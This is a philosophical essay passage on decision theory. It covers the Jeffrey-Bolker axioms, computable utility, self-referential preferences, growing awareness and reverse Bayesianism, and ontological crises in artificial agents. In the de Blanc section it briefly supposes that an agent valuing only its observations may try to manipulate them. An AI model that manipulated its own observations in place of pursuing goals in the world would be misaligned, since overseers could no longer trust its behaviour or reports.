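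Acts are propositions the agent can make true. Jeffrey's agent can therefore rank cooperation above defection in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. In Broome's version, you and your twin each get 5 if you both act nice and 1 if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will act as you do, acting nice has utility 4.5 and acting nasty has utility 1.6.

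Broome thinks the usual objection, that your choice doesn't affect your twin's, counts against the theory as an account of what to choose, but not as an account of what is good. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice. That seems an adequate reply when the question is what an agent can rank.

### The axioms

The domain is a Boolean algebra, a collection of propositions that contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. The agent ranks every proposition in it except the impossible one. The ranking must be complete and transitive and meet three further conditions.

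- Continuity applies to a sequence of propositions, each more specific than the last or each less specific, that closes in on A. If A ranks strictly between B and C, so do all the propositions in the sequence from some point on.
- Averaging requires that if A and B are exclusive and A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each.
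- Impartiality concerns a test for whether two equally good, exclusive propositions A and B are equally probable. Choose a third proposition C that excludes both and is better or worse than they are, and check whether "A or C" is as good as "B or C". The test must give the same answer whichever C we choose.

For example, suppose A and B both have utility 0, while C has utility 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.6, then "A or C" has utility 5 and "B or C" has utility 2.5, because A is less probable than B and so gets less weight when averaged with C.

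Averaging is plausible, since a proposition shouldn't be better or worse than every way it could be true. Impartiality is harder to justify without assuming the theory it is supposed to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey's comment that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome thinks Impartiality is no worse than the corresponding axiom in Savage's theory, which has the same defect.

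Averaging also implies that every proposition in the ranking has a probability above zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would have the same utility as A, instead of ranking strictly between A and B.

### No smallest events

*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) presents the theorem that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and the algebra is complete and atomless, then some probabilities and utilities represent those preferences in accordance with Jeffrey's formula. "Complete" has a different meaning here than it does for rankings. An algebra is complete if it contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, however large. It is atomless if every possible proposition in it follows from a more specific possible one.

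An atomless algebra can't contain a proposition that is true in only one world, because no possible proposition would be more specific. The usual justification for atomlessness is that we can always divide a possibility further by specifying how some coin would land. Like Savage's similar assumption about states, atomlessness provides enough small events to measure probabilities precisely.

One such algebra describes endless tosses of a fair coin. Its propositions are the sets of toss sequences that have a probability, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of probability zero. "The first toss lands heads" has probability one half, and specifying the result of each further toss halves the probability again. A complete sequence has probability zero, so it counts as the impossible proposition.

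We can still recover worlds from any Boolean algebra if we assume the axiom of choice, as Holliday (2024) notes. A recovered world is a consistent set of propositions that includes either A or "not A" for every A in the algebra. The coin algebra has c propositions, where c is the number of real numbers, and 2^c such worlds. On the standard account, by contrast, there are more propositions than worlds.

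An agent can rank events without ranking worlds, but we can still describe its preferences as if it had assigned utilities to worlds. The Radon–Nikodym theorem implies that any ranking of the coin algebra that satisfies Bolker's axioms comes from averaging some utility function on individual sequences. The agent's probabilities and its utilities for events together determine that function, except on a set of probability zero.

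### Two sets of probabilities for one ranking

Savage's axioms determine an agent's probabilities uniquely. Bolker's don't, as a small example shows.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first version | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Utility, first version | 2 | −1 |
| Probability, second version | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility, second version | 1 | −2 |

The first version becomes the second if we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its utility in the first version, and divide its utility by the same number. The product of probability and utility doesn't change, so Jeffrey's formula still holds. Higher utilities also stay higher, so both versions rank all propositions the same way. The method works as long as U is above −2 for every proposition in the algebra, because otherwise some of the new probabilities wouldn't be positive.

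The two versions differ on whether rain is more likely than not. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable in an atomless algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites a theorem that two probability functions on such an algebra are identical if they rank all propositions the same way by likelihood.

Savage can determine the probabilities because his agent ranks bets that offer the same prize on different events. Jeffrey's agent may have no propositions that correspond to those bets. This is a serious loss for someone who thinks preferences are our only evidence about beliefs, but it matters less to someone willing to start with the agent's beliefs.

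Broome describes an exception when utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. No such change then keeps every probability positive, so the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. Bolker's axioms allow unlimited utilities because nobody can build a St Petersburg gamble by attaching chosen chances to ever better prizes. But averaging rules out infinite expected values, so the agent must give probability zero to facing such a gamble. Christiano can therefore still object that a reasonable agent would give it some chance.

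### Demski's case against reductive utility

Abram Demski's 2020 post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, an agent's preferences come from a utility function on those worlds, and a program could compute that function.

Demski objects to starting with physics. An agent can have beliefs and preferences about tables or friends without any view about the particles they consist of. If utilities attach to physical configurations, an agent that learns better physics has to work out what its old utility function means in the new terms. This is the problem of ontology. Jeffrey's agent can start with whatever propositions it can consider, and treat physics as one more subject to have beliefs about.

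He also objects to the requirement that an agent be able to compute how good a world is from a full description of it. The requirement seems reasonable, but no agent ever receives such a description. To make decisions, an agent only needs expected utilities given what it knows so far.

### A button that someone may never press

Suppose that every day, forever, an agent can press a button. A history has utility 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility by reading the history one day at a time. If a program could, it would have to output a value close to −10 for a history without any presses after reading some finite number of days, say 1,000. It would output the same value for a history in which the first press came on day 1,001, although that history has utility 10.

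The agent can still calculate its expected utility every day. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to first pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to first pressing it on day 2, and so on.

| Days without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

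Once the agent presses the button, its expected utility stays at 10. Until then, each day's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the two values it could have the next day. For example, the initial 0 is one quarter of 10 plus three quarters of −3.33. Jeffrey's formula requires exactly these averages, and the agent never has to evaluate a complete history.

The calculation is easy because the probabilities follow a simple pattern. Suppose instead that a machine will press the button if and when a certain program halts. A perfect reasoner's expected utility would then depend on whether the program ever halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Logical induction could provide provisional estimates, and Demski has in mind agents that reason this way.

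The example comes from the procrastination paradox. Pressing the button tomorrow is as good as pressing it today, so an agent that always trusts itself to press it tomorrow may never press it. If the agent gives probability zero to never pressing, its expected utility is 10 every day, and no observation will correct it. The event that the button stays unpressed forever isn't in the agent's ranking, yet that is what happens. This can't happen with a computable utility function, because the first n days of any history determine that history's utility to within any given margin once n is large enough. The agent's expectations therefore have to approach the truth.

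### Whether the framework helps

In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real but argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't solve it. A solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their utilities change with observations, and then prove something about how the resulting agents behave. Kosoy also argues that the theory is unnecessary, because infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem while keeping a utility function. As for computability, Kosoy sees little reason to want discontinuous utilities like the one in the button example while the theory of agents with computable utilities is still far from complete.

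The first criticism seems right about Bolker's version of the theory, since the algebra is fixed from the start. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski himself wants to let the algebra vary between states of mind to describe changes in ontology.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) provides part of what is missing. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first they can only imagine dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly the rind. Each has divided the coarse proposition "we split the orange" into finer ones with different utilities.

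London and Mohseni require that an agent's present utility for a proposition equal the utility it expects to assign after drawing such distinctions. Suppose the arborist assigns utility 5 to splitting the orange, and expects to find two equally probable ways of splitting it, with utilities 8 and 2. The average is 5, as required, but an arborist who can choose between them gets 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility.

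This explains how an agent can make finer distinctions, but not how it can replace a concept that turns out to be mistaken. The model also assumes that there is an ideal algebra that contains "all conceivable propositions" and includes the agent's initial algebra.

Kosoy's doubt about discontinuous utilities is harder to settle. Many people would care whether humanity ever goes extinct, however late, which is the same kind of preference as the one about the button. But nobody has to act on infinitely distant differences, and a computable utility function that gives the far future slightly less weight could lead to nearly the same choices.

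### What a computable ranking requires

*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) identifies conditions under which an agent's utility function must be computable. The outcomes can be real numbers, infinite sequences of zeros and ones, or points of any similar space, and the agent ranks all probability distributions over them. These distributions include the simple gambles, which have finitely many outcomes, each with a finite description and a rational probability.

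The theorem requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a continuous ranking. It also requires that, for any simple gamble, one program can list everything strictly better and another can list everything strictly worse. (For gambles with no finite description, the programs list whole regions of nearby gambles.) Under these conditions, some computable utility function represents the agent's preferences.

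The proof gives a method for finding utilities, whereas the usual way of measuring them only establishes that suitable numbers exist. We choose two simple gambles, R and S, with S better, and give them utilities 0 and 1. To find out whether a simple gamble D has a utility below 0.7, we run the program that lists everything worse than a mixture giving S with chance 0.7 and R otherwise, and wait for D to appear. Similar searches from above and below narrow down D's utility as closely as we like.

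The preferences in the button example don't meet the conditions. Never pressing the button is worse than a fair coin toss between pressing it on day 1 and never pressing it. A program that listed everything worse than the coin toss would have to include the history without presses after reading only finitely many days of it. It would then also include histories that match on those days but have a later press, and these are better than the coin toss. Lopez-Wild notes that all computable functions on these spaces are continuous, so no program can avoid this problem.

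Whether the agent can rank the histories depends on how it receives them. If they come with finite descriptions, such as "pressed on day 40 only" or "never pressed", it can easily rank them, along with any simple gambles on them. It can't rank histories that it can only read day by day. Demski is therefore right that an agent can do without a computable utility function, but the agent must then give up a computable ranking of *all* gambles, which Jeffrey's agent doesn't need.

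Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the outcomes form a suitably compact space, such as the infinite sequences of zeros and ones, every computable utility function yields a ranking that meets the conditions. It is an open question whether this holds without compactness, and whether Savage's theorem has a computable version.

### How many exclusive events fit

Every ranked proposition has a positive probability, and at most countably many mutually exclusive propositions can have positive probabilities. So the algebra can't contain uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions. For example, all but countably many propositions of the form "there are exactly n electrons", where n can be any cardinal number, must count as impossible. The same is true of propositions that a dart hits a particular point of the board.

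Bolker's defence, as Broome reports it, is that we can leave out any proposition that a person gives probability zero. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats this restriction as an advantage and requires an agent to rank only events it considers possible. But the dart does hit some point, and an agent need not think that any particular point is impossible. If it would prefer the dart to hit the exact centre, the theory cannot represent that preference, only preferences about small regions.

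The limit applies only to mutually exclusive events, so the algebra can be any size. We could have an independent coin for each member of a set of any size, which would give at least as many propositions as coins. Even a proper class of coins would cause no problem, because each proposition would depend on only countably many of them. So an agent can rank a proper class of propositions, all with positive real probabilities.

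However, its utilities can depend on only countably many of the coins. Suppose each of uncountably many coins adds some positive amount to the total if it lands heads. For some whole number n, infinitely many of these amounts are at least 1/n, and about half of those coins land heads, so the total is infinite. An agent that cares about uncountably many independent matters can't satisfy Bolker's axioms.

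### Propositions about the agent's own preferences

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory because the theory's algebra can include propositions about the agent itself, even self-referential ones. Jeffrey's agent can rank "I will pick up the pen", for example. But the algebra can't include every proposition about what the agent wants, because Kaplan's paradox still arises without complete worlds.

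Ding and Holliday (2020), in *Another Problem in Possible World Semantics*, prove that Kaplan's assumption fails in every complete Boolean algebra, with or without atoms. The proof, applied to wanting, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that for every proposition p in the algebra, "the agent wants only p" is also in the algebra and is possible. These propositions exclude one another, so there are as many exclusive propositions as there are propositions.
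2. Since the algebra is complete, every selection of these exclusive propositions has a disjunction in the algebra. Different selections have different disjunctions.
3. So there are at least as many propositions as selections of propositions, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

The failure is much worse in Bolker's theory. A complete atomless algebra has at least as many propositions as there are real numbers. The claims that the agent wants only A, for different propositions A, are mutually exclusive, so only countably many of them can have positive probability. The agent must therefore assign probability zero to wanting only A for almost every A.

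Ding and Holliday mention that an incomplete algebra can satisfy Kaplan's assumption. One example is the algebra of propositions that finitely many coin tosses can settle. There are countably many, so we can number them p₁, p₂, and so on. Suppose the agent wants only pₙ if the first heads comes on toss n. This has probability 1/2^n, so each proposition in the algebra might be the only one the agent wants. But the algebra can't contain "what the agent wants is false". If that were p₅, then whenever the first heads came on toss 5, it would be true exactly when it was false. This agent can have preferences about every finite series of tosses, but none about whether it gets what it wants. Bolker's theorem doesn't cover this agent, although the agent can still use Jeffrey's formula if it starts with probabilities and utilities.

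Dropping worlds allows a weaker principle, which Ding and Holliday call Split. Applied to wanting, it requires that if p is true, some observer can't rule out either that p is true and the agent wants it or that p is true and the agent doesn't want it. No theory with worlds can allow this for every p, because if p is true in only one world, that world settles whether the agent wants p.

An atomless algebra can always accommodate both possibilities. In Ding and Holliday's proof, whether the agent wants p in effect depends on the toss after the one that settles p. For example, if p is "the first two tosses land heads", the agent might want p when p is true and the third toss lands tails. Split also implies that the agent always wants something, since otherwise "the agent wants nothing" would be a counterexample.

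Exact self-knowledge causes a further problem. If an agent knows all its utilities exactly, every proposition about them is either certain or impossible. If it is unsure of its utility for rain, it still can't give positive probability to "my utility for rain is exactly x" for every real number x, because these propositions exclude one another and so only countably many can have positive probability. It could instead spread its probability over ranges, such as "between 0.3 and 0.4".

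Such an agent also can't make sense of every sentence about its utilities. If we assign utility 0 to a truth that is certain, an example is the sentence G, defined as "G doesn't have utility 0".

- If G has utility 0, the agent knows this, so it is certain that G is false. G then has probability zero and no utility at all, which is a contradiction.
- If G doesn't have utility 0, the agent knows this too, so it is certain that G is true. G then has the utility of a certain truth, which is 0, and this is also a contradiction.

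The algebra avoids the contradiction because it contains no proposition for G to express, but it then leaves out something the agent can say about itself. Alternatively, the agent could be unsure of its own utilities. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that real agents are like this, since they are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own probabilities and utilities. Such an agent can give G a probability of one half and an ordinary utility. G is false if that utility is 0 and true otherwise, but the agent doesn't know which.

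## Preferences over a domain that can always grow

Instead of ranking everything at once, an agent could respond to these limits by ranking what it can think of now and extending the ranking whenever it thinks of something more. Relativists and potentialists describe domains that grow in this way. The agent can calibrate each new world against two old ones as long as its earlier comparisons don't change. Economists and philosophers have studied whether those comparisons should change in their work on growing awareness. An agent's awareness grows when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, whether or not that possibility is real.

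### New outcomes and new actions

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build states from actions and outcomes, as in the canonical state space. With two actions (owning a firm or not owning it) and two outcomes ($100 or $0), there are four states. Suppose the agent then realizes that either action could lead to a lawsuit that costs $200. Adding this third outcome gives nine states, the original four plus five that involve a lawsuit.

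| Owning | Not owning | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| $100 | $0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| $0 | $100 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $0 | $0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Five states with a lawsuit | | not considered | 0.2 |

The new states receive a fifth of the total probability, and each old state's probability falls by a fifth. The old probabilities therefore stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1.

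Karni and Vierø derive this ratio rule from an assumption about preferences. If two acts have the same outcome as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as it ranked them before the discovery, when they covered only the old states. For example, act A gives a 75% chance of $100 in the first state, and act B gives $100 for certain in the second. Both give nothing in any other state, old or new. Before the discovery, the states had probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, so the agent was indifferent between the acts, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. It must stay indifferent, so the second state must still be three quarters as probable as the first, however much probability the new states take. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes doesn't change, so those outcomes can keep their utilities.

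The theory's name comes from running ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. If the agent later ruled out a lawsuit, it would divide the four remaining probabilities by 0.8 and recover the original ones.

The agent's choice between the two actions can still change. Suppose it values every dollar equally. Before the discovery, owning the firm was worth $70 and not owning it was worth $60. Now suppose the whole 0.2 goes to the state in which owning leads to a lawsuit and not owning pays nothing. Owning is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 200 = $16, while not owning is worth 0.8 × 60 = $48. This doesn't break the ratio rule, because owning the firm now has outcomes in states the agent hadn't considered and so is no longer the function the agent ranked before.

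A new action adds detail to the old states. If the agent still has only the original two outcomes in mind and discovers that it could lease the firm, each of the four states splits in two, making eight. The first state might split into one with probability 0.3, in which leasing pays $100, and one with probability 0.1, in which it pays nothing. The ratio rule applies to the total probability of each pair, and since the four totals must add up to 1, each pair has the same total probability as the state it came from.

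An agent could apply this rule each time the bank offers every act as a contract. When the bank turned the 16 acts on four states into actions, each state split into 16,384. The agent can divide each old state's probability among its 16,384 parts, rank the new acts, and do the same after the next round, although it never gets a complete list of acts.

The ratio rule also covers states that an agent had considered but given probability zero. Ordinary Bayesian learning can never raise that probability. Karni and Vierø's example is the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They didn't know that mosquitoes carried yellow fever and could breed in the water. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

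### Keeping some probability in reserve

The theory leaves open how much probability the new states get. The agent could have given the lawsuit states 0.9 instead of 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory likewise leaves open the probabilities an agent starts with. The comparison is fair, but the agent's old preferences may still give it little guidance about whether to own the firm.

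An agent could prepare for discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent that has beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown outcomes, and assigns a utility to outcomes it can't yet imagine. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) illustrates such beliefs with an urn. The agent gives probability 1/2 to drawing a red ball, 1/4 to a blue one and 1/4 to a new colour. After drawing a green ball, it might split the 1/4 for a new colour into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for further new colours, without changing the probabilities of red and blue.

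If every agent kept a reserve like this, its first ranking would already cover everything, though some of it only as "something else". Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that this label makes sense. To understand it as "whatever I haven't thought of", the agent would need a universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it has thought of, and they suspect that the notion of such a set may be incoherent. They admit that vagueness comes in degrees and that people have beliefs about many things they can't spell out. The worry seems weak for the urn, where "a new colour" has a clear enough range, and much stronger for an agent that wants to reserve probability for anything at all.

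### Discoveries that bear on old questions

Steele and Stefánsson mainly argue against the ratio rule. In one example, you are deciding whether to go to a cinema that will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realize that the language could be easy or difficult. The owner is rather simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you originally thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8. If an easy film has a 0.7 chance of being a thriller and a difficult one has a 0.3 chance, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

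Your preferences change too. Before, you preferred a bet that pays $100 if the film is a comedy to one that pays $90 if it is a thriller, since they were worth $50 and $45 to you. Now they are worth $38 and $55.80, so you prefer the second. You could describe both bets before you thought about language, and you have reversed your ranking without doing anything that looks irrational.

A second example adds a possibility instead of dividing the old ones. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they might be planning your birthday party. Suppose you had given an affair 0.8 and an ordinary friendly visit 0.2, and you now give the party 0.5. By the ratio rule, the affair drops to 0.4 and the ordinary visit to 0.1. But if they are planning a party, they are also just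 friends, so the probability that they are just friends rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio rule therefore holds for "affair" and "ordinary visit" but fails for "affair" and "friends".

One might therefore require only that the probabilities stay the same conditional on one of the old explanations being right. This works for the party, because 0.4 and 0.1 are still 80% and 20% of 0.5, but not for the cinema. All the new possibilities there are more detailed versions of old ones, so conditioning on the old possibilities changes nothing, and the weaker requirement is equivalent to the ratio rule.

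Defenders can divide the change into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of more possibilities, preserving the ratios, and then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, since nothing happens between noticing that films vary in difficulty and drawing the conclusion. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead proposes that the agent first revises which possibilities it recognizes and only then extends its beliefs to them. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems to explain the party case better, since the main difficulty there is deciding which old possibilities the party belongs with.

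If you break the ratio rule, a trader needs to know something you don't to be certain of taking your money. A trader who knew that you were about to think about language could sell you the $100 bet on a comedy for $49 and buy it back for $39. This is like betting against you on a digit of π that the trader already knows. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that growth in awareness takes an agent by surprise, so you couldn't have allowed for it.

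Schipper describes another way to break the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives two states probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and 10% confident in one that gives them 2/3 and 1/3. It always acts on the single prior it trusts most. A discovery then splits both states. There might be ten equally plausible ways to extend the first prior, each getting 9% of the agent's confidence, and only one way to extend the second, which keeps the full 10%. The agent switches to the second, and the ratio of the original states' probabilities changes from 1:1 to 2:1. This depends on acting on only one prior, since an agent that averaged them by confidence would give the original states the same probabilities before and after the discovery.

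Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, proposes a weaker version of the ratio rule that is compatible with the cinema example. It applies only to events made up of states that survive undivided, and no state in that example does. Dietrich imagines someone who thinks war between two countries likely, then considers that one of them would have to attack first, and finds each attack unlikely. The probability of war might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, with 0.05 for each attack, whereas Karni and Vierø's rule for new actions would keep the total at 0.4. Dietrich proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms, modelled on Savage's, maximizes expected utility at every level of awareness and follows the weaker rule when its awareness changes. A further condition requires that enough probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, never change.

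### Replacing the old model of the world

So far the old outcomes have survived each discovery. An agent that adopts a better theory of the world may find that they haven't. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it is no longer obvious which states it should prefer. (Demski's remedy, as described earlier, is not to start from physics.)

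Attaching utilities to the agent's observations would avoid the problem, since its possible observations stay the same. But we usually care about the world itself, and an agent that cares only about its observations may try to manipulate them. So de Blanc looks for a way to carry the old utilities over to the new model. The method covers models with finitely many hidden states, in which actions change the state probabilistically and each state produces certain observations.

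1. Choose a map from new states to old ones, and another map back. Either may be uncertain, sending one state to several others with different probabilities.
2. Use the maps to predict the effect of an action in the new model. Translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. Do the same in the other direction, and for observations as well as actions.
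3. Measure how far these predictions are from each model's own, and adjust both maps to make the total difference as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the expected utility of the old state it maps to.

For example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the first map matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle position with the old second and third positions, with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, it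 would value the five new ones at about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

This is a sensible answer for a corridor, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible movements stay the same, and the search can stop at a map that is better than its neighbours without being the best. Symmetrical models cause a further difficulty. Suppose an agent prefers one of two rooms that look the same, and can only stay put or switch rooms. Exchanging the rooms leaves every prediction unchanged, so the method is as likely to reverse the agent's preference as to preserve it.

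### How far later rankings should agree with earlier ones

Dietrich calls a later ranking faithful to an earlier one if it preserves every comparison the earlier one made. The cinema example shows that an agent can reasonably be unfaithful when it ranks bets or propositions, because their value depends on what is probable, and a new idea can give the agent reason to revise its probabilities. This reason doesn't apply to possible worlds, because a world settles every question, including how difficult the film's language is. Thinking of further worlds therefore tells the agent nothing new about the ones it has already ranked. If it reverses its ranking of two worlds, either it made a mistake before or it has come to care about different things.

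Most agents can't use this argument directly, because they never have complete worlds in mind. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, a possibility settles only the questions the agent has thought of. "A French thriller" was as specific as a possibility could be until the agent thought about how difficult it might be. After that, it covered two possibilities that the agent might value very differently.

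An agent that becomes aware of new outcomes can keep the old ones in the same order and still change its preferences about lotteries over them. Dietrich describes an agent that ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives them utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it ranks three worlds this way, the middle one is as good as a fair lottery between the other two. If it then thinks of a fourth world between the worst and the middle one, the old worlds have utilities of 1, 3 and 4, and the old middle world is now better than the lottery, which is worth 2.5. Dietrich excludes this, as do Karni and Vierø. Dietrich's theory lets an agent change the zero and unit of its utilities when its awareness changes, but the old outcomes must keep their relative distances in utility.

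There is some evidence that people keep their old rankings when new outcomes are added. Schipper reports a 2017 experiment with Ma that found no sign that new outcomes change how people rank the old lotteries. The experiment only added outcomes to lotteries, though, and Schipper thinks stability is less plausible for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change what a person values. Someone who becomes a parent may rank old possibilities differently afterwards. Both rankings can be complete and transitive, but the person has replaced the first with the second rather than extended it to new items.

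### Whether the stages form one ranking

If the agent keeps all its old comparisons at every stage, one can object that it has a ranking of everything after all, which we get by combining the stages.

This doesn't work for every collection of rankings that agree wherever they overlap. Pivato (2024), in *Categorical decision theory and global subjective expected utility representations*, gives the example of an employee who will move to one of three divisions. They hold performance reviews from January to June, from May to October, and from September to February, and she always wants hers as late as possible. Each pair of divisions has two months in common, and her rankings agree about those. But she prefers June to January in the first division, October to June in the second, and January to October in the third, so no single ranking of the twelve months agrees with all three. (One might reply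 that a January at the start of the review period and one near the end are different items.)

Beliefs can fail to combine in the same way. Pivato describes a doctor whose patients may have diseases in any two of three organ systems. Each system has two possible diseases, labeled 1 and 2. For any two diseased systems, the doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that their labels differ. Patients with diseases in all three systems die before the doctor sees them. In such a patient, at least two labels would match, so at most two of the three pairs could differ. But three 80% chances would make 2.4 pairs differ on average. So no probabilities for all three systems together fit the doctor's beliefs, even though the beliefs about different pairs agree about each single system. Pivato questions whether a rational agent needs to combine its beliefs and preferences at all when no decision ever depends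 on the result.

A domain that only grows is different, because later stages contain the earlier ones. Suppose any two stages are both contained in some further stage, and further stages never change old comparisons. We can then call one item at least as good as another overall if some stage ranks them that way.

- Any two items appear together in some stage, which ranks them, so the overall ranking is complete.
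- Any three items appear together in some stage, whose ranking is transitive, so the overall ranking is transitive.

This argument fails for the employee only because no division offers January, June and October together. If an agent's stages fit together, the argument seems to produce a ranking of everything the agent could ever come to consider.

The result may still not cover everything we can build from the stages. Suppose each discovery adds one state that is exactly as probable as each old one. After n states, each has probability 1/n, and the ratios between their probabilities never change. But no ordinary probability distribution gives infinitely many states the same positive probability. The agent can compare two acts that differ in only finitely many states, because some stage contains all of them. The stages don't determine how it should compare an act that pays $100 in every second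 state and nothing elsewhere with one that pays $100 in every third state and nothing elsewhere.

A potentialist answers more generally that there is no final stage and no completed collection of all the stages. We can combine any stages that exist together, but the result is another stage, which the agent can extend again. The potentialist can still say that, however the agent extends the domain, it can rank any two items it comes to consider and will keep to that ranking.

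This answer requires the agent's preferences to be stable, which the cinema example calls into question. Linnebo's method of translating ordinary reasoning into claims about possible stages works only if later stages don't overturn what held at earlier ones. If the agent may reverse its preferences, "this is better than that" can be true at one stage and false at the next, so the agent doesn't have a single ranking even potentially. A potentialist who wants such a ranking therefore does best to apply the answer to worlds and lotteries over them, where stability is easiest to defend.

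Absolutists reply that when the potentialist says the agent can rank *whatever* it comes to consider, "whatever" already covers everything. If the claim is about all the items there could be, those items are a domain. If it leaves some out, the agent might be unable to rank those. The potentialist will answer that "however the agent continues" does not refer, even implicitly, to a collection of continuations. Neither side can easily prove the other wrong here, because they disagree about whether that kind of possibility is basic.

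But the rejoinder has different consequences for different agents. An agent might follow a fixed rule, such as preferring worlds with more happy people. That rule already determines how any two worlds compare, including worlds the agent will never think of. If absolutists are right that we can talk about all worlds, this agent ranks all of them now, and becoming aware of more worlds only changes which comparisons it has noticed.

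Karni and Vierø's agent has no such rule. Its preferences about $100 and $0 don't determine how bad a lawsuit would be. It might come to regard the lawsuit as slightly worse than losing $200, or as far worse, and either ranking would be consistent with the old one. No further stage could keep all the comparisons from both continuations, so the argument for an overall ranking doesn't apply to all of the agent's possible stages taken together. It does apply to the stages the agent actually goes through, but those cover only what the agent considers.

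Even if an absolutist is right that the theorist talks about everything, it doesn't follow that this agent ranks everything. In Dietrich's theory, for example, the set of objective outcomes contains every outcome that figures in any context, but Dietrich uses the set to describe the agent from outside and doesn't suppose that the agent has it in mind. Someone may be able to rank any item that comes up without yet having a preference about every item that could come up.
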